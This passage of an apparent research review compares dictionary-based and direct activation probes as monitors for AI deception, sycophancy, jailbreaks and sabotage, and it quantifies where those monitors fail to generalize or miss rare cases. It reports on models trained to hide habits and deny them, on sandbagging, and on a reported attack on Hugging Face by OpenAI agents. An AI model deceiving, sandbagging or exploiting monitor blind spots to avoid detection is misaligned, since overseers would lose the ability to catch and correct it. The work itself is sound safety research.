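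| Detector | Role of the labelled examples | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector | Set the direction | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Set the direction | 0.940 |
| Rating by a language model | None | 0.929 |
| Latent with the best AUC on the training examples | Select the latent | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Set the weights | 0.914 |
| Latent whose description supplied the concept | None | 0.695 |
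| First principal component of the positive examples | Select the texts to analyze | 0.652 |

The difference vector and the linear probe were statistically indistinguishable. Adding 3,600 harmless texts per concept, which reduced the share of positive texts to about 1%, did not change the methods' ranking much.

Each concept came from the description of one of the dictionary's latents, which should have given the dictionary an advantage, but that latent scored only 0.695. Using labels to choose a different latent raised the score to 0.917. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak performance partly to the descriptions, which often cover particular words rather than the broader concept. Word counts did nearly as well as the best methods, so much of the task was recognizing vocabulary, and the methods could rank differently on a subtler behavior.

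If labels are used to select the latents, a good score is only weak evidence that the dictionary has learned meaningful concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values scored within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when a probe could use five latents.

### Deception and sycophancy

Two studies from 2026 examine the model's own behavior. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained detectors on 1,000 examples of invented, omitted and exaggerated facts, using layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B. They fitted each type of detector once on raw activations and once on the latents of a dictionary with 131,072 units. They then tested the detectors on four other kinds of lie, including false claims to be human and denials of having hazardous knowledge.

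Logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.50 on raw activations and 0.48 on latents. Both detectors performed at about chance, so their similar scores are not evidence for or against the dictionary. On denials of hazardous knowledge, the AUCs were 0.35 and 0.31, meaning that both detectors tended to score the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

Moustafa and colleagues calculated an upper bound that gives a more useful comparison. After each answer, they asked the model whether it had been deceptive and filled in "No" as its reply. For each kind of lie, they then trained a new probe on half of the resulting activations. On the other half, the average AUC was 0.77 whether the probe used raw activations or latents. The dictionary therefore preserved most of the signal that a probe could find, at least at that layer. They did no significance tests, so differences of one or two hundredths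 mean little.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, looked for sycophancy in two smaller Gemma models. On 400 activations, the raw probe classified 100% correctly and the dictionary probe 93% to 100%, depending on the dataset and random seed. They still preferred the dictionary probe because they wanted to find and retrain the neurons responsible for sycophancy, and could pick out candidates from its few large weights.

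The study is weak evidence for either side, and its perfect score may be misleading. The sycophantic answers followed prompts that pressed a false belief on the model, for instance by claiming that a panel of experts had agreed on it, while the honest answers followed neutral versions of the same questions. A probe could therefore get every case right by detecting the pressure in the prompt rather than the model's reaction to it. O'Brien and colleagues also report accuracies of around 60% for the raw probe and 80% for the dictionary probe elsewhere in the paper, again on familiar data, and don't explain the discrepancy.

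### Must a dictionary probe lose?

Many of these experiments are based on the argument that a detector using latents can never beat one using activations. The latents are calculated from the activation, so they cannot contain any information about the danger that the activation lacks.

With unlimited labelled data and a classifier flexible enough to learn any function, a direct probe on the raw activation will do at least as well as any detector that uses dictionary latents. If x is the raw activation, f(x) is the list of latent activities and g is the detector, then g(f(x)) is also a function of x, so the best function of x must be at least as good. The synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso comes close to providing unlimited labelled data, since it can generate millions of labelled activations. Direct probes scored 0.974 on F1, and the best dictionary reached about 0.88. F1 combines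 the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught.

A linear probe on dictionary latents can separate classes that a linear probe on the raw activations cannot, even though the latents are computed from those activations. Suppose that harmless activations lie at x = 0 along some direction, and dangerous ones are split evenly between x = 3 and x = −3. Any linear score along that direction ranks half the dangerous cases above the harmless ones and half below, for an AUC of 0.5. If the dictionary has two latents with activities max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1), a linear probe can add them to get 2 for every dangerous case and 0 for every harmless one, which separates the classes perfectly.

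*Stop Probing, Start Coding* argues that superposition makes such cases likely, because a flat boundary in the space of concepts can become curved when the model compresses those concepts into fewer dimensions. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at a time, a nonlinear method needs on the order of 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear one about 20,000, while typical activations have a few thousand. But a sparse autoencoder benefits only if its dictionary is good, and in the paper's experiments the learned directions were often badly wrong. Curvature also does not seem to have mattered much on the 113 tasks, where plain logistic regression came first most often even though the baselines included a neural network and decision trees, which can learn curved boundaries from raw activations.

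The argument also ignores the cost of learning from few examples. A trained probe's error has two parts, the error of the best probe of its kind and the additional error from having to estimate that probe. The argument concerns only the first. In the earlier example with 4,096 entries, 20 labelled examples gave an AUC of 0.73 for the full difference vector, but 0.995 within 50 unlabelled directions that contained 80% of the squared class difference. With m examples of each class, the classes end up this many standard deviations apart:

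all 4,096 entries: 25 / √(25 + 8,192/m)

50 directions: 20 / √(20 + 100/m)

The two detectors perform equally well at m ≈ 1,286, or about 2,600 labelled examples. The lossy basis gives the better detector with fewer examples, and the raw activations do with more. With unlimited data, the AUC approaches 0.9992 for the lossy basis and 0.9998 for the raw activations, so in this example the lost information lowers the AUC very little.

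Real direct probes catch up sooner than in the example, because the example spreads the noise evenly over all entries and uses no penalty on the weights. A dictionary probe also has to find its 50 directions using the same few labels. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant latents each have a standard deviation of 1. With ten examples per class, the largest chance difference between class means will be about 1.5, the same as the true difference for a latent with an AUC of 0.86. With 512 examples per class, it shrinks to about 0.2. Scarce labels therefore make it harder to select the right latents when the smaller basis should be most valuable, which may be why Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit even with a handful of examples.

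In their first post, Subhash and Josh noticed that dictionary probes tended to do better relative to the baselines on tasks that a single latent could already do. With mislabelled data, the largest wins came on tasks that involved detecting whether a text contained a particular phrase.

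## Detectors on inputs unlike their training data

A deployed monitor has to work on conversations unlike its training data, including ones in other languages or formats and ones written to evade it. On the eight tasks where Kantamneni and colleagues changed the inputs after training, direct probes generalized better than dictionary probes overall, although many researchers had expected the opposite.

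That expectation came from an argument about sparsity. A direct probe can put a little weight on thousands of directions, so it can fit any small pattern that happens to separate its training examples. A probe on a few meaningful latents can capture only the main differences between the classes. If those are the differences that matter, the probe should ignore accidental cues and generalize better to new data.

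### Noise, accidental cues and true signal

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, tested this argument in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise predicts the label only on the training examples, a spurious correlation predicts it only on data from the same source as those examples, and true signal predicts it on data from any source.

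More training data from the same source corrects for noise but not for an accidental cue, because the cue predicts the label in the new examples too. A test set from that source won't reveal the problem for the same reason. In Anthropic's biology data, for example, academic formatting was an accidental cue that marked harmless requests.

Suppose a probe can use two latents, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. One tracks the danger, and its mean differs by 2 between the classes. The other tracks an accidental cue, and its mean differs by 3 in the training data. The best linear probe on both gives them weights of 2 and 3. In new data, the cue may stop predicting the label or even predict the opposite one.

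| Latents in the probe | AUC in the training source | AUC when the cue is uninformative | AUC when the cue is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger and cue | 0.995 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Danger only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cue only | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The sparsity argument holds for a probe on the danger latent alone, which is the most robust of the three. But the usual method keeps the latents with the largest difference Δᵢ between the classes. If it keeps only one, it keeps the cue latent, and the resulting probe generalizes worse than the probe on both latents. Limiting the number of latents therefore helps only if the true signal is also the strongest one in the training data, or if the latents are chosen using something other than the training labels.

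Spreading a probe's weight over many directions can protect it when some of them fail on new data. Suppose ten independent latents each differ by one standard deviation between the classes, and five of them stop distinguishing the classes on new data. The AUC of a probe that weights all ten equally falls from 0.99 to 0.87. A probe on just one latent starts at 0.76 and has a 50% chance of dropping to 0.5.

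### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues trained probes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in user requests. The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests, for instance as role play, to try to keep the model from refusing, and placed some harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. They labeled each request by what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused.

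The shifted test data came from other collections, including one of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. It also used disguises and harmless tasks absent from the training data. Where disguises differed in strength, the researchers used the weaker ones for training. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted test examples.

The direct probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent fit the training data. A dictionary probe with about 20 latents fit the training data and classified new examples from the same source almost perfectly, but did clearly worse on the shifted data. Choosing the latents by Δᵢ or with a penalty on the weights gave similar results.

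Google had trained the published dictionary on general text rather than on conversations with the model, so Smith and colleagues trained it further on conversations. This closed about half the gap between the dictionary and the direct probe. Training a new dictionary entirely on conversations worked about as well. Adding the probe's prompts to the dictionary's training data made no significant difference.

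The most informative result came from a probe on the dictionary's whole reconstruction. Its AUC was 0.0018 below the direct probe's on new examples from the training source and 0.048 below on the shifted data, a gap about 27 times as large. The direct probe ranked about 1 in 1,000 pairs of shifted examples in the wrong order, while the probe on the reconstruction misranked about 50 in 1,000. For the dictionary with further training on conversations, the gaps were 0.0024 on the training source and 0.039 on the shifted data.

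This probe could use every latent, so its sparsity does not explain its loss in performance. The reconstruction had lost information that the direct probe relied on. This may have hardly mattered before the shift because the training source offered many redundant clues, and the reconstruction kept enough of them. After the shift, fewer clues still worked, and the missing ones mattered more. A comparison on familiar data can therefore understate how much using a dictionary hurts performance.

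Smith and colleagues considered four explanations for the dictionary probes' poor generalization. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary could not represent it with a few latents. The dictionary may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form, or it may lack some of them. Or latents may represent accidental cues as well as they represent the true signal, as in the example with two latents, so a sparse probe is no more likely to use the signal than the cues. They suspected a mixture of these causes. Better training might fix distorted concepts and add missing ones, but it would not help if harmful intent is inherently complicated.

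The team had already used the latents to find and remove some formatting differences, which presumably helped the direct probe too. The experiment and other groups' negative results led the team to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

### Direct probes often fail as well

An AUC of 0.999 on unfamiliar data is unusual. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), direct probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. Some had an accuracy close to zero because they put nearly every example on the wrong side of the threshold.

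In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much worse probes perform on datasets they weren't trained on. He collected 18 datasets with 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts, including attacks hidden in emails and other documents that a model has to process. He then trained probes on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the direct probe's AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. Across four models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

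Many of these datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can predict the label by recognizing the dataset. This does not fully explain the gap, which was 12.5 points in accuracy on five datasets that contain both kinds.

A dictionary probe had an AUC of 0.838 in the same test, well below the direct probe's 0.912. The dictionary probe used layer 27 and the direct probe used layer 31, but the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference, since direct probes were slightly more accurate at layer 27 than at layer 31.

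Fomin also looked for accidental cues among the latents. For each latent j he compared its weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight after leaving out dataset i:

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

If a latent's weight falls from 2 to 0.3 when one dataset is left out, the ratio r is 0.3/2 = 0.15, and the latent probably helped mostly by recognizing that dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important latents were shortcuts. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using latents and 89% using raw activations, so the dictionary made this accidental cue easier to read in this experiment. However, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the shortcut latents do not appear to cause the drop in performance on unseen datasets, so finding them does not necessarily explain why a probe fails.

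Better training data can stop probes from relying on some cues, without a dictionary. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes for detecting whether a model is facing a test or a real user. At every layer, standard probes misclassified over 94% of real-use prompts as tests when the prompts were in a benchmark's format. Probes trained on pairs in which format and context varied independently tracked the context. In the example with two latents, this corresponds to reducing the difference along the cue from 3 to zero, so the best probe gives the cue no weight.

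David and Fomin improved direct probes by changing the prompt. After the user's message, they added a short instruction to classify the input, and they read the activation at the end of that instruction. On datasets the probe had never seen, this raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points and improved results in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were large on models from Meta and Google and small on Alibaba's Qwen, whose scores were already high. On the Meta and Google models, asking the model to sort the message into "A" or "B", with no meaning attached to the letters, worked as well as asking whether the message was malicious.

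In earlier tests on GPT-4o, Tillman and Mossing similarly found that probes that used a question about the danger generalized at least as well as direct probes with the same score on familiar data. This held in all four tests.

### Translated requests and real customer messages

The best-known result in favor of dictionaries is from Bricken and colleagues (2024), who trained classifiers for requests about biological weapons on synthetic prompts and tested them on other sets. One set contained synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and others converted to base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits. On this set, the dictionary probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the direct probe 0.90, a larger gap than on the original prompts. In one example, putting a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia into text-message shorthand changed the direct probe's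 classification but not the dictionary probe's.

When Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, however, the direct probe did slightly better on prompts written by people, which are arguably closer to real use than base64. They called their results preliminary and recommended raw activations for applications where performance matters most.

They also trained a classifier on the residual x − x̂, the part of the activation missing from the dictionary's reconstruction. Adding its output to the latents closed the gap in cases where the latents alone had done worse than raw activations. More surprisingly, the classifier trained on the residual alone did about as well as those trained on the latents or the raw activations.

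This may be evidence that the dictionary missed much of the danger, but Bricken and colleagues suggest that it could instead result from the penalty on activity, which shrinks the latents. As calculated earlier, a concept of strength a gets an activity of only a − λ/2, so λ/2 stays in the residual, in the same direction, every time the concept occurs. A classifier fitted to the residual can use even a small remnant if the rest of the residual is also small. The same danger could then be fully readable from both the latents and the residual. They did not test this explanation, but because it is possible, finding a danger in the residual does not prove that the dictionary lacks it.

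Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also reported that latents outperformed raw activations, with an average F1 score above 0.8. Their classifiers transferred to toxic comments in other languages without further training. Fomin reached a comparable score on a single jailbreak dataset, but found a gap of about 8 points when he held out whole datasets.

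A commercial test came closer to deployment conditions. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for personal data in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The detector had to mark every token in a name, address, phone number or email address. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained it only on synthetic messages and had no access to the real ones, which varied more in length and format.

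Goodfire used Llama-3.1-8B as a separate model to read the messages and trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents on English and Japanese text. On real messages, the dictionary probe found more of the personal data than the direct probes, including those with attention pooling, and its performance dropped much less between synthetic and real data. Rakuten put the dictionary probe into use. A smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task matched the dictionary probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of those tokens was enough.

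Goodfire's business is interpretability, so the company had an interest in this outcome, but it included strong competing methods and reported that one of them did as well or better. The comparison may still favor the dictionary, because the dictionary probe and the main direct probe both used decision trees. These split the data on one input at a time, which suits latents better than the entries of a raw activation. Bricken and colleagues also found that latents beat raw activations when the classifier was a decision tree. But Goodfire had also tried logistic regression, which does not split on single entries, and chose trees for the direct probe because they performed best.

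### A benchmark with losses on every model

The most lopsided comparison comes from SAEGuardBench, a benchmark for detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, Rahman (2026) compared eight detection methods on six datasets and four models, and found that dictionary probes did worse than direct probes on every model.

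| Model | AUC on raw activations | AUC on latents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

The disadvantage persisted across layers, with wider dictionaries, with nonlinear classifiers, and when the test data came from different datasets than the training data.

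The AUC of 0.477 for Llama-3.1-8B is slightly worse than guessing, yet Fomin's dictionary probe reached 0.838 on datasets outside its training data, using the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The low score therefore probably reflects the particular dictionary, layer or data, and is weak evidence about dictionaries for that model in general. Excluding this result, the losses are still large, ranging from 0.05 to 0.24.

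Rahman attributes the losses to the training objective, which rewards a dictionary for explaining variance, so it can discard directions that vary little but separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. Jolliffe described the same failure for principal components, and it is plausible for dictionaries because leaving out a rare concept adds p × a² to the reconstruction error. As evidence, Rahman examined the directions related to safety and found that one component held 13% of the variance in the reconstructions but 58% in the residual. The loss is therefore uneven, but these percentages do not show how much of the signal is gone, because 58% of a small residual can be less than 13% of a large reconstruction.

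### Why the experiments disagree

The results conflict partly because the direct probes left very different amounts of room for improvement. No dictionary could have noticeably beaten an AUC of 0.999. The direct probe in Anthropic's translation test had an AUC of 0.90 and used only simple pooling, and Bricken and colleagues noted that attention pooling might improve both kinds of probe. Goodfire's result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because its direct probes included attention probes and the task required classifying each token.

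Pooling may account for both the gain and the loss in Anthropic's study. Taking each latent's maximum over a prompt did best on the synthetic sets, but using only the last token did better on the human-written prompts. The maximum gives a classifier roughly 100 times as many active latents per prompt, which Bricken and colleagues thought might let it overfit the synthetic data. In Google DeepMind's experiment, by contrast, the maximum was only slightly better than reading a single token at the end of the user's message. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model already gathers information about harm at that token, which would leave little for pooling to add.

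The data used to train the dictionary also matters. Anthropic's dictionary for the translation test was trained on a mixture that was 90% biology, and adding biology data improved results on every test set except the human-written one. Goodfire's training data included Japanese text, and its dictionary probes beat direct probes on Japanese and mixed-language data but not on English alone. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a dictionary is more likely to learn a concept that occurs more often in its training text. However, relevant text may not be enough, since using conversation data closed only half the gap at Google DeepMind.

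The kind of shift also seems to matter, but a change of language does not always favor the same method. Dictionaries did well on Anthropic's translations and on Rakuten's messages, but the latent for "living room" failed on French, and OpenAI's dictionary probe generalized poorly from English to other languages. The reason may be that Anthropic and Goodfire had both prepared their dictionaries with text relevant to the task, while the dictionaries that failed were general ones. With so few experiments, this is only a guess.

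Results are more consistent for malicious prompts from new datasets or with new disguises. Google DeepMind, Fomin and Rahman all found that direct probes did better, even though they used different models, dictionaries and test data. Goodfire suggests that its results differed because its shift, from synthetic to real messages, was larger than those in earlier work, and because its smaller dictionary split concepts less. Neither explanation has much evidence yet.

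### Does a sparse probe test the dictionary?

Marks accepted Google DeepMind's measurements but argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a probe on a few latents might generalize no better than a direct probe. He considered the arguments for expecting it to generalize better somewhat weak. He therefore thought the negative result should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole more than for sparse autoencoders in particular.

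Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Google DeepMind post, replied that he had changed his mind because of much more than this experiment, including absorption, missing concepts and failures on other tasks. But he still thought the result was evidence against dictionaries. He would have been content if the dictionary probe had performed almost as well as the direct probe. He thought a large gap suggested that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the dictionary was poor.

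Marks's objection applies to the probes on a few latents but not to the probe on the whole reconstruction, which had no limit on the number of latents and still lost 0.048 after the shift. That loss is evidence about the dictionary itself, but it is unclear how much of the sparse probes' shortfall it explains.

A reader of the post raised a different doubt, that a dictionary could describe the model correctly and still lose on the benchmark. People wrote the benchmark's labels, so a direct probe learns their idea of harmful intent. A good dictionary would contain the model's concept, which may differ slightly. The reader proposed predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of matching human labels. Human labels are the right target for a monitor of user requests, but the proposed test would be fairer where the danger is the model's own behavior.

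*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests how well a perfect dictionary would work, using synthetic activations whose true concepts are known. The label depends on one concept, which appears in training with a second concept but never with a third, so a probe can use the second concept as a cue. The test data pairs the first concept with the third. With the true dictionary and a separate search for the best sparse combination of its entries for each activation, a probe classified about 97% of these cases correctly, even with 10,000 concepts.

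With up to 500 concepts, a classical method could learn a good dictionary, and accuracy was 92%, compared with 83% for a direct probe. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. Neither more training data nor replacing their encoder with the search helped.

So a good enough dictionary can improve generalization, at least when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Marks's objection. But the label in this experiment depends on a single concept, and Smith and colleagues doubted that harmful intent does. The probe could also use all the latents. On eight real text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8%, direct probes 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. None of those tasks withheld combinations of concepts, so they do not show whether the advantage on synthetic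 data carries over to real text.

An experiment that used principal components instead of a dictionary gives some support to the sparsity argument. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on deception in role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on two datasets of lies about insider trading and one of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). Direct probes had AUCs of 0.706 and 0.874 on the insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging.

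Yoo and Skapars then kept the top 100 principal components of the training activations and searched for the subset on which a probe would transfer best. The search used labelled examples from each target dataset, but the probe itself was still trained on the role-play data. With between 8 and 15 components, the AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the results of probes trained on the target data. A classifier that uses a few well-chosen directions can therefore generalize much better than one that uses them all.

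The components were hard to pick without target data. Choosing the same number by highest variance did much worse on the two harder sets. Ranking components by their weight in a probe trained on the role-play data did about as well as using the full activations. Such a probe often relies most on components that are accidental cues, as in the example with two latents.

Choosing components by their descriptions worked better than either ranking. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, then rate how well the contrast would carry over to other situations. A probe on the 19 components with the top rating reached an AUC of 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set, closing 78% of the gap to the best subset. The method helped least on sandbagging, the target least like the training data, where the probe reached 0.662 and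 closed 25% of the gap. This is close to the test that Marks called fair, which limits a probe to inputs chosen by understanding what they represent, but here a language model did the judging and the components did not come from a dictionary. The experiment covered one model and one training set.

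## Rare behavior, few examples and false alarms

Some of the behaviors that developers most want to catch are very rare. If a model sabotages its user's work in one conversation out of a million, its developers have very few examples of sabotage to train a probe on. The finished probe will process 999,999 harmless conversations for each one it is meant to catch, and any of them can set off a false alarm. A probe that learns well from few examples can still raise too many false alarms, so the two problems need separate treatment.

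### The arithmetic of false alarms

Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are genuine is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous, and the monitor catches 95% of dangerous conversations with a 1% false-positive rate. In a million conversations, it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, or roughly 10,500 false alarms for every true one. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, finding one dangerous conversation takes more than 800 hours.

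Higher recall hardly helps, since even perfect recall would leave 10,000 false alarms per true one. In this example, the false-positive rate must fall to about one in a million for half of all alarms to be genuine, which happens when (1 − p)f = pr. If the base rate were one in a thousand, the original monitor would raise only about ten false alarms per true one.

A false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per task. Monitors for AI agents often score every step of a task. If 1% of harmless steps trigger an alarm, and the errors are independent, a harmless task of 50 steps has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40% chance of triggering at least one. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same tasks, which lowers that figure.

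A probe's AUC is a poor guide to its recall at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents under pressure, replayed Gemini agents' work through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied linear probes to that model's activations. The probe for falsified statements had an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that 2% of neutral turns exceeded, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.979 would correspond to a recall of about 79% at the first threshold and 71% at the second. Some neutral turns therefore probably score much higher than a normal distribution would predict. The comparison is inexact because the benchmark counts false alarms by turn and catches by run.

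Developers can measure a very low false-positive rate because harmless conversations are plentiful. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million harmless conversations without a false alarm. Recall is harder to measure because there are few known cases of a rare behavior. A detector that catches all ten known cases could still have a true recall of 75%.

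### What ten positives can teach

To see how few positives limit a direct probe, take activations with 3,584 entries, as in Gemma-2-9B. Suppose that each entry varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and that the class means lie 10 apart. Negatives are plentiful, so their mean is known almost exactly, and all the error in the difference vector comes from averaging n positives. Each entry then has an error variance of 1/n, and the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is about

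10 / √(100 + 3,584/n)

Along the estimated direction, the classes are 10 times this cosine apart.

Suppose a dictionary learned without labels contains a latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the true direction. A monitor can use the latent's direction without estimating anything from the positive examples.

| Detector | Cosine with the true direction | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Recall at one in a million |
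|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vector, 1 positive | 0.16 | 0.88 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Difference vector, 3 positives | 0.28 | 0.975 | 67% | 2% |
| Difference vector, 10 positives | 0.47 | 0.9995 | 99% | 47% |
| Difference vector, 35 positives | 0.70 | above 0.9999 | above 99.9% | 99% |
| Ready-made latent | 0.70 | above 0.9999 | above 99.9% | 99% |

The difference vector computed from ten positive examples has a nearly perfect AUC and nearly perfect recall at a 1% false-positive rate. But at a false-positive rate of one in a million, it misses more than half of the dangerous cases, because the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the harmless mean and the average dangerous case is only 4.67 above it. The ready-made latent misses about 1% at the same false-positive rate.

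The difference vector overtakes the latent at about 35 positives. For a latent whose cosine with the true direction is c, the crossover comes at

n = 35.84 × c² / (1 − c²)

This gives 12 positives for a cosine of 0.5 and 153 for a cosine of 0.9. The factor 35.84 is the number of entries divided by the squared distance between the classes. The distance is smaller when a danger is harder to separate from harmless text, so a probe then needs more positives to match a good latent.

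The calculation assumes that such a latent exists, which is doubtful for rare behavior because learning rare concepts does little to reduce a dictionary's training loss. It also assumes that someone picks the right latent, which is difficult because real positives share features unrelated to the danger. Ten cases of sabotage from one coding project have the same programming language, subject and format, and latents for those features will separate them from ordinary text too. A difference vector picks up the same accidental features. Picking the right latent would be easy if the others differed between the classes only by chance, because the largest chance difference among 131,000 irrelevant latents on a single positive would be about 4.5 standard deviations, well below the correct latent's 7.

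Experiments with real dictionaries have not shown the advantage that the model predicts. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from adding dictionary probes, even with a handful of training examples. They measured AUC, which could hide the benefit. In the model, with ten positive examples, the latent leads by only 0.0005 in AUC but by about 50 percentage points in recall at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The choice of measure can explain only part of the result, though, because AUC had plenty of room to improve on many of their tasks. The tasks also mostly concerned ordinary subjects, which a general dictionary should cover better than sabotage. Assuming a latent with a cosine of 0.7 is therefore probably optimistic.

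### Many negatives and synthetic positives

The model correctly predicts that extra negatives help. Training on ten positives and only ten negatives, rather than all the available negatives, would double the error variance and cut recall at a false-positive rate of one in a million from 47% to about 10%. Using all the negatives reduces the error variance of the difference vector as much as doubling a balanced training set would.

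Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether extra negative examples improve probes for detecting spam in emails and dishonest answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave under pressure. They trained probes on a small number of positives with either an equal number of negatives or a much larger set (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). With 1 to 10 positives, the larger set raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the larger set hardly changed the AUC.

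The benefit did not clearly carry over to new data. When the spam probes were applied to text messages, the larger set of negatives raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3 points.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam emails from the few real ones. Adding one synthetic email for each real one raised recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real positives. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance fell on average, though dictionary probes kept improving. They suspect that the probes that got worse had begun to learn the style of the generated emails. But spam is a simple concept that language models can imitate well. If a model is barely capable of some misbehavior, it may not be able to write varied examples of it, and it would be hard to check whether the examples were realistic.

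### Stand-ins for real misbehavior

In September, Fortune (2026) reported that rogue behavior by OpenAI's agents was more widespread than people had believed, but at that time OpenAI had released details only of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, an open-source platform. One detailed real case is far below the crossover of 35 positives in the example above. A long incident can yield thousands of activations, but they count for much less than thousands of independent examples because they share a task and a setting.

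Researchers therefore train probes on behavior they have instructed a model to show. The best-known example is the deception probe from Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes how it works. Each training pair places the same truncated fact after an honest and a deceptive instruction, a design that Bajwa and Poesio also used. The probe learns from the activations on the last five tokens left after truncation. In use, it averages its score over the assistant's answer, and its threshold is set so that 1% of answers to ordinary instructions exceed it.

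Apollo reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The method, as described, averages the scores within each answer and sets a threshold that 1% of answers exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all answers and used their 99th percentile as the threshold, which gives long answers more influence and does not guarantee that 1% of answers trigger an alarm. Correcting this lowered recall on role-play deception from 96% to 73.2%. The probe's direction did not change, so the drop came entirely from the new threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter recall.

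*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out another problem, which is that the training labels record whether the instruction was deceptive rather than whether the model lied. In one control experiment, the responses made no true or false claims, so none could be a lie, but the probes still separated the honest instructions from the deceptive ones. When the model produced its own responses in a game, such probes did not consistently rank actual lies above honest answers. Dictionary probes have the same problem because they learn from the same labels.

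### Do probes trained on instructed lies transfer?

Cooney and colleagues compared two kinds of lying. In one test, they prompted 31 models to lie about facts the models knew. In the other, they used 13 model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. These had learned hidden habits, such as making up citations or deliberately failing at mathematics, and denied them when asked. They still mentioned the habits in their written reasoning, which gave some assurance that the denials were lies.

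Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The Apollo probe's median score fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the denials, barely better than guessing. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary instructions was in the wrong place. The probe also did badly on a model that had only been prompted to conceal what it believed about the user's gender, so training was not the only cause of the failure.

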